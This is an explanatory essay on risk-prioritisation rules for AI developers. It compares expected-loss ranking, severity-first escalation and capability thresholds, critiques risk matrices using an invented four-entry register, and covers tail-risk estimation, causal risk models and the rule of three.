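# Severity-first escalation, capability thresholds and probability-weighted ranking of AI risks

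## What a rule for prioritising risks has to decide

Risk prioritisation is how an organisation decides which risks to deal with first and how much to do about them. Airlines, nuclear plants and banks have done it for decades, mostly under rules from regulators and standards bodies. The companies that build the most capable AI models began publishing their own rules in 2023, and lawmakers have since started to require such rules.

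Prioritising risks is difficult because they vary in both probability and severity. The same company can face a modest loss that happens nearly every year and a disaster that will probably never happen. Under one common rule, staff multiply the probability of each harm by its size and deal with the largest result first. Under another, they refer anything that could end in catastrophe to the organisation's leaders, however unlikely it seems. AI companies have added a third rule, which makes certain safeguards compulsory once a model shows a certain ability. These rules mostly answer different questions, although they can look like competing answers to the same one.

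### The vocabulary

A *hazard* is a condition or capability that could lead to harm. The international standard vocabulary, reproduced unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines it as a "source of potential harm". The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), an order for the US aviation regulator's own offices, applies the word to any condition or object that could cause or contribute to an aircraft accident or a lesser incident. With AI models, the hazard is often an ability, such as skill at finding flaws in software. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) insist that such an ability is a source of risk and not itself a risk. A test score for hacking skill leaves out who would use the skill, against which target, and how harm would follow.

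*Severity* is how bad a harm would be if it occurred, regardless of how likely it is. A plane crash with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening is as severe as the same crash with a one-in-ten chance.

*Likelihood* is the estimated probability of the harm over a stated period or number of uses. The period matters because a 1% chance per year is nearly a 10% chance per decade. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore calls for the same time frame for every risk on an organisation's list.

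The rule also has to specify what it means by a probability. The Society for Risk Analysis glossary (2018) distinguishes two main senses. A frequentist probability is the share of times an event would happen if the same situation were repeated endlessly. A subjective probability is a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance is as unsure of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is red. A car insurer can estimate frequencies from millions of past claims, but nobody has a comparable record of engineered pandemics, so any figure for them is a judgement. A careful person may be quite unsure of that figure, putting it at perhaps one in ten million but possibly far higher.

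*Expected loss* is probability times severity, summed over the possible outcomes:

expected loss = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

where each p is the probability of one outcome and each s its severity. A 10% chance of losing $1 million together with a separate 1% chance of losing $20 million gives $100,000 plus $200,000, or $300,000. Quinn and colleagues call the same product "exposure". It is one measure among several, though. The Society for Risk Analysis lists it beside others, warns that none of them is the risk itself, and adds that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for individual risk, "but not otherwise". It is easy to see why one would say so. An insurer with a million policies pays out something close to the average each year. A society exposed to a single catastrophe never experiences the average, because it gets either the catastrophe or nothing.

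One alternative is to consider the whole range of possible losses. Quinn and colleagues illustrate this with a curve that plots, for each size of loss, the chance of losing at least that much. In their example, an imaginary organisation has roughly a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. The far end of such a curve, where losses are enormous and the chances tiny, is called its tail. A *tail risk* is therefore an extremely severe harm that is very unlikely by the usual estimate. Touzet and colleagues caution that analysts who are short of time or money may underestimate such catastrophic outcomes.

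A *risk register* is an organisation's list of identified risks, with their ratings, owners and planned responses. The template from Quinn and colleagues has columns for the risk's description, likelihood, impact (their word for severity), exposure and priority, the type and cost of the response, the owner and the current status. They want the description to be specific enough to analyse, so "I'm worried about floods" would need to become something like "If a hurricane causes a storm surge, it could flood the data center", as a start. Accepted risks stay on the list, and NIST's *Risk Register* glossary entry includes them among the current ones.

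A *risk matrix* is a table that assigns a priority or a score to each combination of likelihood band and severity band. The UK government uses one in its National Risk Register to compare risks such as pandemics and cyberattacks. Matrices are popular because they need only rough judgements, but those rough judgements can also put risks in the wrong order.

### Four decisions

An organisation that has filled in its risk register still has four things to decide, and it can easily decide one and assume it has decided the rest.

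*Ranking* decides which risks get attention first. Organisations rank risks because their staff and money are limited. A rank only compares a risk with the others on the same list, so the lowest-ranked risk at a reckless company may be intolerable, while even the top one at a safe company may be trivial.

*Escalation* determines who decides what to do about a risk, by passing it to a more senior person or body who alone may accept it. In the process that Quinn and colleagues describe, risk officers analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and propose further action. Senior management makes the final decision, which then goes back to the people responsible for the risk day to day. Escalation doesn't require ranking risks. A firm can tell its engineers to take anything that might kill someone to the board, and they can follow that instruction with only one risk in front of them.

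*Triggering* decides which safeguards become compulsory. Someone sets a condition in advance, along with the consequence that follows if it is met. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a leadership that orders its organisation to avoid every risk with high likelihood, high impact and costs above $500,000. Whoever fills in the risk register then has no discretion about the type of response. Much of the appeal is that people have the argument before a product is waiting to ship.

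A rule for *acceptance* determines when to proceed. The standard vocabulary defines acceptance as an informed decision to take a particular risk. This means accepting the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The usual test is whether that risk is within a *risk threshold*, a limit on the likelihood of harm of a given severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the British nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The paper also separates acceptance from the choice between options. A developer that finds a model's risk acceptable still has to choose between releasing it to everyone, releasing it gradually and holding it back for more work.

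The four can differ without contradicting one another. A board might accept a low-ranked hazard and order nothing new, while a regulator might rank a hazard near the top and be unable to do much about it. The FAA policy provides for that situation, in which the law, the technology or the cost prevents the agency from reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Its staff must then record the analysis and the reasons for their decision, apply whatever controls they have, and keep monitoring.

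A rule meant to rank risks can also determine, without anyone noticing, which ones are escalated and which are accepted. Quinn and colleagues allow organisations to set a minimum exposure for the register, which is sensible for the many risks too small to be worth recording. But exposure is probability multiplied by impact, so a very improbable catastrophe can have the same exposure as a stolen laptop. If both fall below the minimum, senior managers never see the catastrophe, and the organisation accepts it by default. The guide offers some protection by warning against arbitrary omissions and letting context and stakeholders' priorities influence the order, but whether that is enough depends on someone noticing that a risk is missing.

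Ziosi and colleagues describe a different mix-up in AI. Developers mostly state their criteria for acceptable risk as capability thresholds, so thresholds meant to trigger safeguards are also used to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues think this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because a capability threshold is not directly tied to a concrete accident or its probability.

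### Three rules

*Probability-weighted ranking*: order risks by expected loss, or by a score that stands in for it, and work down from the top.

Under *severity-first escalation*, every hazard whose harm could exceed a set level, the *severity floor*, goes to a senior person or body, whatever its estimated likelihood. Only that person or body may accept the hazard.

*Capability thresholds*: once a model shows a stated ability, or tests cannot rule the ability out, put the stated safeguards in place.

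Each rule suits a different decision. Probability-weighted ranking puts risks in order and helps divide a budget among them. Severity-first escalation determines who decides about a risk, and so who may accept it, but it doesn't help a board facing three catastrophic hazards choose where to start. Capability thresholds determine when to trigger a response. Deciding whether to accept a risk also requires a standard for how much residual risk is too much, which none of the three rules provides.

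The three rules also need different information. Probability-weighted ranking needs a likelihood and a severity for every risk, so a bad estimate of either can put the risks in the wrong order. Severity-first escalation needs only a judgement of how bad things could get, so poor probability estimates don't affect it, but someone can trigger it by imagining an extreme harm, however unlikely. The immediate input to a capability threshold is a test result, although whoever set the threshold must have had some harm in mind.

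An organisation can use all three rules together, and older industries do something similar. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with requirements that apply however improbable the failure, such as the rule that an airliner must still climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. The three rules still conflict when resources are scarce, chiefly senior people's time and safety staff, and when one rule ranks a hazard last but another requires immediate action on it.

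### An illustrative register

Comparing the rules requires applying them to the same set of risks. The risk register below covers one year at an imaginary AI developer, and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

| Entry | Harm | Likelihood in the year | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Privacy leaks | 0.9 | $2 million |
| B | A fraud campaign | 0.2 | $50 million |
| C | A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | $5 billion |
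| D | An engineered pandemic | Best estimate 0.0000001 (1 in 10 million), with a 1% chance that the true probability is 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion |

Each harm is one that the developer's models might cause or help someone cause, and the figures describe the risk before the developer takes any new measures. The harm in D is five million times the harm in A, but A is nine million times as likely as D on the best estimate.

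Entry D has two probabilities because its assessors are unsure which one is right. They put 99% of their belief on 1 in 10 million and 1% on 1 in 1,000, a probability ten thousand times as high. The Society for Risk Analysis would call this a degree of belief about a frequency. In real life the other entries would carry some doubt of the same kind, but the register leaves it out to keep the arithmetic short. The register also assumes that each harm happens at most once in the year, at a single fixed cost, and independently of the others. Quinn and colleagues would want it to include more, such as separate entries for events that might happen together.

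The severities count harm to everyone, not just to the developer. Corporate registers often count only the company's own losses. The difference might be small for A and B, but it is huge for C and D, because a company's owners can lose roughly no more than the company is worth. In a register of the company's own losses, a $10 trillion pandemic would therefore count about the same as a bankruptcy.

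A rule also has to decide whether to express risks in money. Quinn and colleagues encourage organisations to do so where feasible, because it makes their priorities easier to defend. Ziosi and colleagues object that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify, which they regard as central to AI. Deaths are the hardest case. People dispute whether a life can have a price, and those who think it can disagree about the figure. A million deaths would account for all of entry D's $10 trillion at $10 million each, but only a tenth of it at $1 million each. The developer could count expected deaths instead, a measure that the Society for Risk Analysis also lists, but then privacy leaks and fraud, which seldom kill anyone, would almost disappear from the register.

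## Ranking risks by probability times severity

Probability-weighted ranking puts a register in order of expected loss, the probability of each harm times its severity.

The main argument for the method is that it makes different kinds of risk comparable. Two sensible managers could disagree about whether a privacy leak or a blackout deserves more attention. If each estimates the probability and severity of both, they can at least see where they disagree. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* relies on the same idea, that an organisation can compare injuries, environmental damage and harm to its reputation all at once if it can express them in common terms, such as money.

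The other argument is that ranking by probability times severity makes better use of a limited budget. Suppose the imaginary AI developer can afford to halve either the chance of a fraud campaign or the chance of privacy leaks. Halving the fraud risk prevents $5 million of harm on average, and halving the privacy risk prevents $0.9 million. An organisation that makes hundreds of such choices and always chooses the larger reduction will very probably suffer less total harm than one that prioritises whichever risks are in the news. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

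The money should go where each dollar reduces expected loss the most, which may not be the top-ranked risk. If nothing affordable would reduce the fraud risk, its high rank is no reason to spend money on it.

The method also lets someone rate a $10 trillion loss as more than 10,000 times as bad as a $1 billion loss, perhaps because a society might never recover from the larger one. Decision theorists do this by averaging *utility*, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person deciding, instead of dollars.

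### The register in expected losses

On the best estimate of each probability, the example register comes out as follows.

| Entry | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| B. Fraud campaign | 0.2 × $50 million | $10 million |
| C. Grid cyberattack | 0.001 × $5 billion | $5 million |
| A. Privacy leaks | 0.9 × $2 million | $1.8 million |
| D. Engineered pandemic | 0.0000001 × $10 trillion | $1 million |

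The pandemic comes last, so a board that worked down this list and ran out of money after three entries would do nothing about it. An observer might conclude that multiplying by probability always ranks catastrophes low.

But the calculation left out the 1% chance, in the assessors' view, that the pandemic's true probability is 1 in 1,000. To get the probability that they should act on, they have to average the two figures, weighting each by how much they believe it:

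0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000101

That is about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the best estimate. Multiplying it by $10 trillion gives an expected loss of about $101 million, ten times that of the fraud campaign, so the pandemic moves from last place to first.

Nearly all of the $101 million comes from the possibility the assessors consider unlikely. If the true probability is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is $1 million. If it is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion, and a 1% chance of that adds $100 million to the average. The mistake was to use a "best estimate", meaning the single most believable value, in a formula that requires an average. The two are close when the uncertainty is small or roughly symmetrical, but they can be far apart when the best estimate is tiny and the true probability might be much larger.

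The same correction would have little effect on the likely risks in the register. Privacy leaks already have a 90% chance of happening, so even certainty would raise their expected loss only from $1.8 million to $2 million. A probability of 1 in 10 million could be too low by a much larger factor. Using best estimates instead of averages therefore tends to push rare catastrophes down a ranking and leave ordinary risks about where they were.

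The new ranking depends heavily on the 1% of belief that the assessors give the higher probability. The pandemic stays ahead of the fraud campaign as long as the higher probability gets at least 0.09%. The assessors could therefore lower the 1% to 0.1% and the pandemic would still come first, but someone who dismissed the higher probability entirely would put the pandemic last again. The arithmetic is sound, but it is hard to say whether anyone can estimate such numbers for AI, or whether a tiny chance of an enormous harm should be allowed to dominate the sum.

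### The register on a risk matrix

Many organisations never do this arithmetic. They use a risk matrix instead, numbering its likelihood and severity bands and multiplying the two numbers. Five bands by five is the most common size in the oil and gas industry, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine. The developer might use these bands:

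| Score | Likelihood in the year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $1 million |
| 2 | 1–10% | $1–10 million |
| 3 | 10–50% | $10–100 million |
| 4 | 50–80% | $100 million–$1 billion |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over $1 billion |

Privacy leaks score 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, which makes 10. The fraud campaign scores 3 × 3 = 9. The grid attack and the pandemic each score 1 × 5 = 5.

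So A outranks B, although B's expected loss is more than five times as large. A fraud campaign costs 25 times as much as the privacy leaks, but its severity score is only one and a half times as high, because the score rises by one each time the dollar loss rises tenfold. The scores are only labels for the bands, so multiplying them is not the same as multiplying probability by severity.

C and D tie, although the pandemic would do 2,000 times as much harm. The top severity band has no upper limit, so a loss of $1.1 billion and the end of civilisation both get a 5. JPT describes an oil-industry matrix with the same problem. Its top band starts at $20 million, so it also covers a $50 billion loss, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

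The lowest likelihood band has a similar problem, since it covers everything from just under 1 in 100 down to 1 in 10 million and beyond. No hazard in it can score more than 5, however severe. If the pandemic had a 0.9% chance, its expected loss would be $90 billion, and it would still rank below privacy leaks. Averaging over the uncertainty no longer helps, because it raises the pandemic's probability a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000, which is in the same band, so the score stays at 5.

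### What a matrix can put in order

Better bands would remove some of these errors, but Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that many would remain however the bands were drawn. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can also give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller risk higher.

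The ratings can even be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that likelier harms tend to be milder. Suppose a matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, divides each into a low and a high band at 0.5, and is used for risks whose two scores always add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 on each axis falls in the low band both times, and its product is about 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.1 and severity 0.65 gets a higher rating because its severity is in the high band, but its product is only 0.065. The matrix gets every such comparison along this line backwards, so ranking the two risks at random would do better. The example register follows the same general pattern. From A to D, each harm is less likely and more severe than the one before, as one would expect of any list that runs from everyday nuisances to catastrophes.

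Cox also worked out which matrices avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the result and sets out three conditions for how organisations colour the cells. Green marks the lowest priority, red the highest and yellow those in between.

- *Weak consistency*: every risk in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every risk in a green cell.
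- *Betweenness*: a small increase in likelihood and severity cannot take a risk straight from green to red.
- *Consistent colouring*: risks with equal expected losses get the same colour, at least approximately, and at least for red and green.

The last condition can only hold approximately. Points with equal expected loss lie on a curve, along which likelihood falls as severity rises, but the cells have straight edges, so the curve always cuts through some of them.

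Weak consistency alone means, for instance, that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose the developer coloured the cell for 10–50% and $10–100 million green, and the cell to its right, for 10–50% and $100 million–$1 billion, red. A 49% chance of losing $99 million would be green, with an expected loss of about $49 million, while an 11% chance of losing $101 million would be red, with an expected loss of only about $11 million. The same problem arises at any shared edge, because the green cell always contains some risks with a higher expected loss than some in the red cell.

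The three conditions imply that every cell in the leftmost column (lowest severity) and the bottom row (lowest likelihood) must be green, and that no cell in the second column or second row can be red. With three colours, this leaves only one possible pattern for a three-by-three matrix and one for a four-by-four matrix. The three-by-three pattern has a single red cell, in the top right corner.

This result is a problem for anyone concerned about tail risks. A matrix that meets Cox's conditions has an entirely green bottom row, so it gives the lowest priority to every hazard in the lowest likelihood band, including the most severe. On a four-by-four matrix with equal bands, that band covers all likelihoods below 25%.

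The theorem assumes that severity has a maximum, but removing the maximum, as in the developer's matrix, doesn't help. The cell that holds both C and D then covers expected losses from almost nothing to more than $90 billion. It can't be green, because it contains larger risks than some in the red corner, or red, because it contains smaller risks than some in the green corner. It has to be yellow, and the board learns little from a yellow cell that could contain a risk of almost any size.

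### How the choice of scale changes the ranking

Cox's results concern what matrices could do at best. To study their use in practice, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, collected 30 papers by petroleum engineers that presented matrices as good practice. They found that every one broke at least one of Cox's conditions.

The main example comes from a published assessment of a drilling problem, a well losing fluid. The assessment covers three possible outcomes and uses a matrix with six bands on each axis. Most of the 30 papers gave the highest number to the worst band, but five gave it the lowest, so in those five a low product means a high priority. The direction of the numbering should make no difference to the ranking.

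| Outcome | Likelihood | Loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1–5 million | 20 (ranked 1st) | 6 (ranked 2nd) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20 million | 15 (ranked 2nd) | 8 (ranked 3rd) |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 12 (ranked 3rd) | 5 (ranked 1st) |

Reversing the scale moves the blowout from last to first without any new information about the well. For a later test, Thomas and colleagues used representative losses of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million, which give expected losses of $1.2 million, $1.25 million and $2.5 million. The blowout is therefore the largest risk, which the usual scale ranks last and the less usual one happens to rank correctly.

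Reversing the scale, so that 1 is the highest rating and the lowest product ranks first, can change the order of the risks. In the developer's register, privacy leaks then score 1 × 4 = 4, the grid attack and the pandemic 5 × 1 = 5 each, and the fraud campaign 3 × 3 = 9. Privacy leaks stay first, but the fraud campaign falls from second place to last, even though it has the largest expected loss on the best estimates.

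The ranking also depends on the width of the bands. Thomas and colleagues redrew the severity bands so that each upper limit was a fixed multiple of the one below, then varied the multiple. On the low-is-worst scale, the blowout ranks last with a multiple of 3.0, second with 3.2 and first with 3.4, even though the estimates stay the same. Few engineers could say why 3.4 would be a better multiple than 3.0. The ranking in the developer's register is just as sensitive to where the bands are drawn. If the top likelihood band began at 95% instead of 80%, privacy leaks would score 8 and drop below the fraud campaign.

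People also disagree about what the bands mean. One of the 30 papers used "frequent" for events that happen more than once a year, while another used it for events that happen more often than once in ten years. Printing the definitions on the matrix may not solve this. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants interpreted "very likely" as a probability as low as 0.43, even though the guidelines defined it as above 0.9.

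### Why past losses are a poor guide to the largest ones

Even a perfect scoring method needs probabilities and severities, and the obvious source is the record of past losses. This works well for many risks, such as car insurance, where the average claim barely changes from year to year because no single crash is large enough to shift it.

It works badly for *heavy-tailed* risks, in which large losses become rarer so slowly that they account for much of the total. Imagine a risk that costs something every year, and for which a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare:

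| Loss in the year | Probability | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.9 | $0.9 million |
| $10 million | 0.09 | $0.9 million |
| $100 million | 0.009 | $0.9 million |
| $1 billion | 0.0009 | $0.9 million |
| $10 billion | 0.00009 | $0.9 million |
| $100 billion | 0.000009 | $0.9 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.000001 | $1 million |

The true expected loss is $6.4 million a year. Suppose an analyst estimates it by averaging 30 years of records. There is a 74% chance that none of those years had a loss of $100 million or more, in which case the average will be about $1.8 million, less than a third of the true figure. Even a record with one such year would typically average only about $5 million. The analyst will underestimate this risk about 94% of the time.

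The remaining 6% or so of records include a very large loss and overestimate the expected loss, some of them enormously. The errors cancel out over all possible histories, but the analyst has only one, which probably doesn't include a very large loss. The analyst can't easily tell from such a record that anything is missing. If the table continued past $1 trillion, each extra row would add $0.9 million to the expected loss without changing a typical 30-year record.

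Some matrices build this mistake into the likelihood scale, with bands such as "has happened in the company" and "has never happened in the industry". Wolters Kluwer's *risk matrices*, a guide from a software vendor, warns that such a scale gives an event the lowest possible score just because it has never occurred. Every unprecedented catastrophe would therefore get the lowest likelihood score.

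### The case for keeping matrices, and what better design can repair

People who use matrices know about at least some of these flaws but often keep using them. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reported that when Bratvold presented the criticisms at a conference, practitioners in the audience replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. A coloured grid gets engineers, lawyers and executives talking about the same list, and most of them will never read a probability distribution. Bratvold answered that a matrix leads people into "the wrong conversation".

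Thomas and colleagues concede in a footnote that a matrix may be better than nothing, since anything that gets people to discuss risks will help. This is a fair reason to hold the discussion but a weaker reason to use the matrix's scores, because people could have the same discussion over a plain list of estimated probabilities and costs. Thomas and colleagues also knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and they think the matrices' supporters are responsible for producing one.

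If the matrix is only a prompt for discussion, someone can point out that the pandemic looks too low. The UK Ministry of Defence also describes using the matrix as a screening tool to decide which issues "need not be considered further at this time". Errors matter more in screening, because a risk dropped at this stage may not get another look.

Some of the defects are fairly easy to repair. The developer could make every band ten times as wide as the one below, extend both scales far enough to cover the whole register, and add the two scores instead of multiplying them. Adding works because each extra point now stands for a factor of ten. Suppose that severity scores run from 1 for $1–10 million up to 7 for $1–10 trillion. Likelihood scores run from 8 for anything above 1 in 10 down to 1 for anything between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, with a value on a boundary going into the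 lower band. The register then looks like this:

| Entry | Likelihood score | Severity score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Privacy leaks | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| B. Fraud campaign | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| C. Grid cyberattack | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| D. Engineered pandemic, best estimate | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| D. Engineered pandemic, averaged | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Apart from the tie between A and C, this ranking matches the order of expected losses. B is ahead of A, D no longer ties with C, and averaging the pandemic's probability correctly puts the pandemic first. Reversing both scales would also do no harm, because adding the scores would then give the same order in reverse.

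As another repair, *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes issuing public warnings from a matrix based on probabilistic forecasts of a hazard's severity or impact, and includes a method for checking afterwards how good the warnings were. Wolters Kluwer suggests giving the worst severity category the highest priority regardless of probability. That would prevent catastrophes from being overlooked, but it abandons probability-weighted ranking for that category.

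A risk matrix is imprecise however its bands are chosen. Even in the redesigned version, two entries with the same total can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which collects examples of illogical rankings, cites this imprecision as a reason to use numbers throughout and proposes a quantitative tool based on diagrams of how an attack could unfold. A better matrix also can't improve the estimates that go into it. If the assessors had written down only their best estimate for the pandemic, it would rank last under the new scores.

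Cox adds that an organisation can't use the categories alone to decide how to divide its money, because they leave out what each safeguard costs and how much risk it removes. For a board setting a budget, this may be the most practical reason to go back to the underlying figures.

### Scores in current AI guidance

AI guidance often uses probability and severity to assess risk, but it seldom requires multiplying them. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, without specifying how to combine them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) adopts this definition for its catalogue of AI risks.

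The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code that helps developers of the most capable models comply with the EU AI Act. It commits companies that sign it to assessing the large-scale risks of their models and justifying how they decide which risks are acceptable. They estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and may express the result as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in some other adequate form. A company could therefore report the risk of a pandemic as "unlikely, high impact", or it could report the full range of its uncertainty, which would give a regulator much more information.

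The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) uses a simple risk matrix for Australian government agencies. A team that wants to use AI rates the likelihood and consequence of each type of risk, then finds the overall rating in a table. The team must also explain each rating and state any assumptions or uncertainties behind it. This is sensible, and probably enough for a chatbot that answers tax questions. But a note about uncertainty doesn't change the rating, so a reader who looks only at the ratings would miss it.

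In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review ten techniques from other industries and make the fullest case for using matrices at AI companies. They "strongly recommend" them because matrices are easy to use and let a company compare catastrophic risks with its ordinary financial and legal ones. But they point out that the ratings depend on how finely someone divides the risks. If the developer split its grid attack entry into ten, one per regional grid, each would have an expected loss of only $500,000 and fall below the best estimate for the pandemic, although the total risk would be the same.

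Koessler and Schuett suggest changing the standard design for catastrophes by adding a "global" category above "catastrophic" and giving more weight to severity than to likelihood. A global harm of middling likelihood could then outrank a major harm that is almost certain. Where the likelihood is too uncertain to rate, they would replace it with *vulnerability*, a judgement of how weak the existing safeguards are. The engineered pandemic would rate high on vulnerability if a determined user could easily get past the model's refusals, even if nobody could say how many such users there are.

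## Estimating the likelihood of AI catastrophes

Koessler and Schuett suggest rating vulnerability instead of likelihood, which spares a company from guessing a probability. But without a probability, the company can't calculate an expected loss, so it has no way to tell whether the pandemic in the example register deserves more money than the fraud campaign. Because there are no past cases to count, analysts have to calculate the probability from estimates for each step leading to a catastrophe, infer it from how long none has happened, or ask experts.

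### From hazard to harm

Touzet and colleagues describe risk modelling as combining two tasks. Scenario building traces the causal path from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation puts numbers on the steps. Engineers often draw the path as a tree. They either work back from a disaster to the failures that could cause it, or work forward from one failure to everything that could follow. Nuclear engineers first did this on a large scale in 1975, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts.

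The grid cyberattack in the example register could come from a model like this. Suppose there is a 1 in 8 chance that a capable group attempts the attack in a given year with the AI model's help. The group then has to break into a utility's network, reach the systems that control the power, and keep them shut down for days. If each of these steps has a 1 in 5 chance of success, the probability of the whole attack is

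1/8 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/1,000

which is the figure in the register.

This multiplication is correct only if success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. That is doubtful here, because the same AI model helps with every step. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is very good at hacking. If it is, each step succeeds 80% of the time, and if not, each step succeeds only 5% of the time. Any single step still has a 20% chance of success overall, but the chance of getting through all three rises from 0.8% to about 10%. The attack's probability becomes about 1 in 80, and its expected loss rises from $5 million to $64 million.

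Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, although it is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling every such connection quickly becomes unmanageable, since five estimates have ten possible pairs and ten estimates have 45. It is easier to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, and multiplying these estimates gives the right answer. In the example, the first step would stay at 20%, but the second would rise to 65% and the third to 79%, because a group that has got that far probably has a good AI model.

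The last stage is to work out how uncertainty in the inputs affects the final estimate, usually with a Monte Carlo simulation. The modeller replaces each figure with a range of plausible values. A computer draws one value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The wider the spread of the results, the more uncertain the estimate.

### A model of ransomware attacks

One of the first published models of this kind covers cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the yearly cost of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains the method. The example they worked out most fully is ransomware against small firms, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's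 data and demand payment. They began with the cost if the criminals had no useful help from AI:

| Input | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.8 million |
| Expected loss per year (the product) | $102 million |

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at each stage of an attack. Most of the inputs came from security companies, surveys and police reports, whose figures often differ. For example, estimates of the mean ransom payment across companies of all sizes ranged from about $550,000 to $3.9 million.

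To add the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two existing tests of hacking skill, one made up of puzzles and the other of real software flaws. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each input would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve a given task from the tests. They gave a best guess and a plausible range, then revised their answers after discussing them with one another. This took so much of the experts' time that Murray and colleagues did it for only one kind of attack, ransomware against small firms. For the other kinds, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts. They also ran the simulation for small-firm ransomware to compare its estimates with those of the human experts.

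In the simulation based on the imaginary experts' answers, ransomware against small firms cost between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year with the best AI of October 2025. That range covers the middle 90% of results. AI raised the average cost, but the most likely single value was $103 million, almost the same as without AI, so looking only at that value would miss the increase. The highest 5% of results contribute at least $87 million to the average. For AI that could solve every task in both tests, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

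The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large. Oddly, the imaginary experts' estimates also implied that AI reduced the expected loss from two of the nine kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons. The imaginary experts thought that current AI tools would sometimes get in a skilled attacker's way, and they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average by cutting off the highest values. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from the estimation method.

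The model also leaves out how defenders would respond, which probably makes its estimates too high. It may miss the most extreme losses, which people find hard to estimate intuitively. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as ranking risks by priority.

Ransomware risk is unusually easy to estimate because criminals attack companies every day and several organisations count the attacks. If the plausible range for ransomware is still 200-fold, the range for an AI-assisted pandemic should be far wider.

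### What a record without incidents shows

A developer might reply that its models have been in use for years without causing a catastrophe. The *rule of three* can be used to assess how strong this evidence is. If an event has the same probability in each of n independent trials and never happens, one can be 95% confident that this probability is below about 3/n. This is because an event with probability p per trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never happening in n trials, which is 5% when p is about 3/n and smaller when p is higher.

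For example, 3,000 trials without an incident suggest a probability below 1 in 1,000. This method works well for a component that a factory can test thousands of times, but it is of very little use for rare catastrophes. Ten years without a pandemic would rule out only a yearly probability above about 26% (the 3/n shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small n). It would take 30 million years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly probability is below 1 in 10 million, the best estimate in the register.

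Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help much. A billion harmless conversations would put the probability of catastrophe below 3 in a billion per conversation. But at 3 in a billion, another billion conversations would lead to three catastrophes on average.

Even these weak limits hold only if every trial is alike. AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so most of a record without catastrophes comes from less capable models and may be poor evidence about newer ones. Aviation regulators set numerical targets for the worst failures, but they can compare those targets with a long record of similar aircraft.

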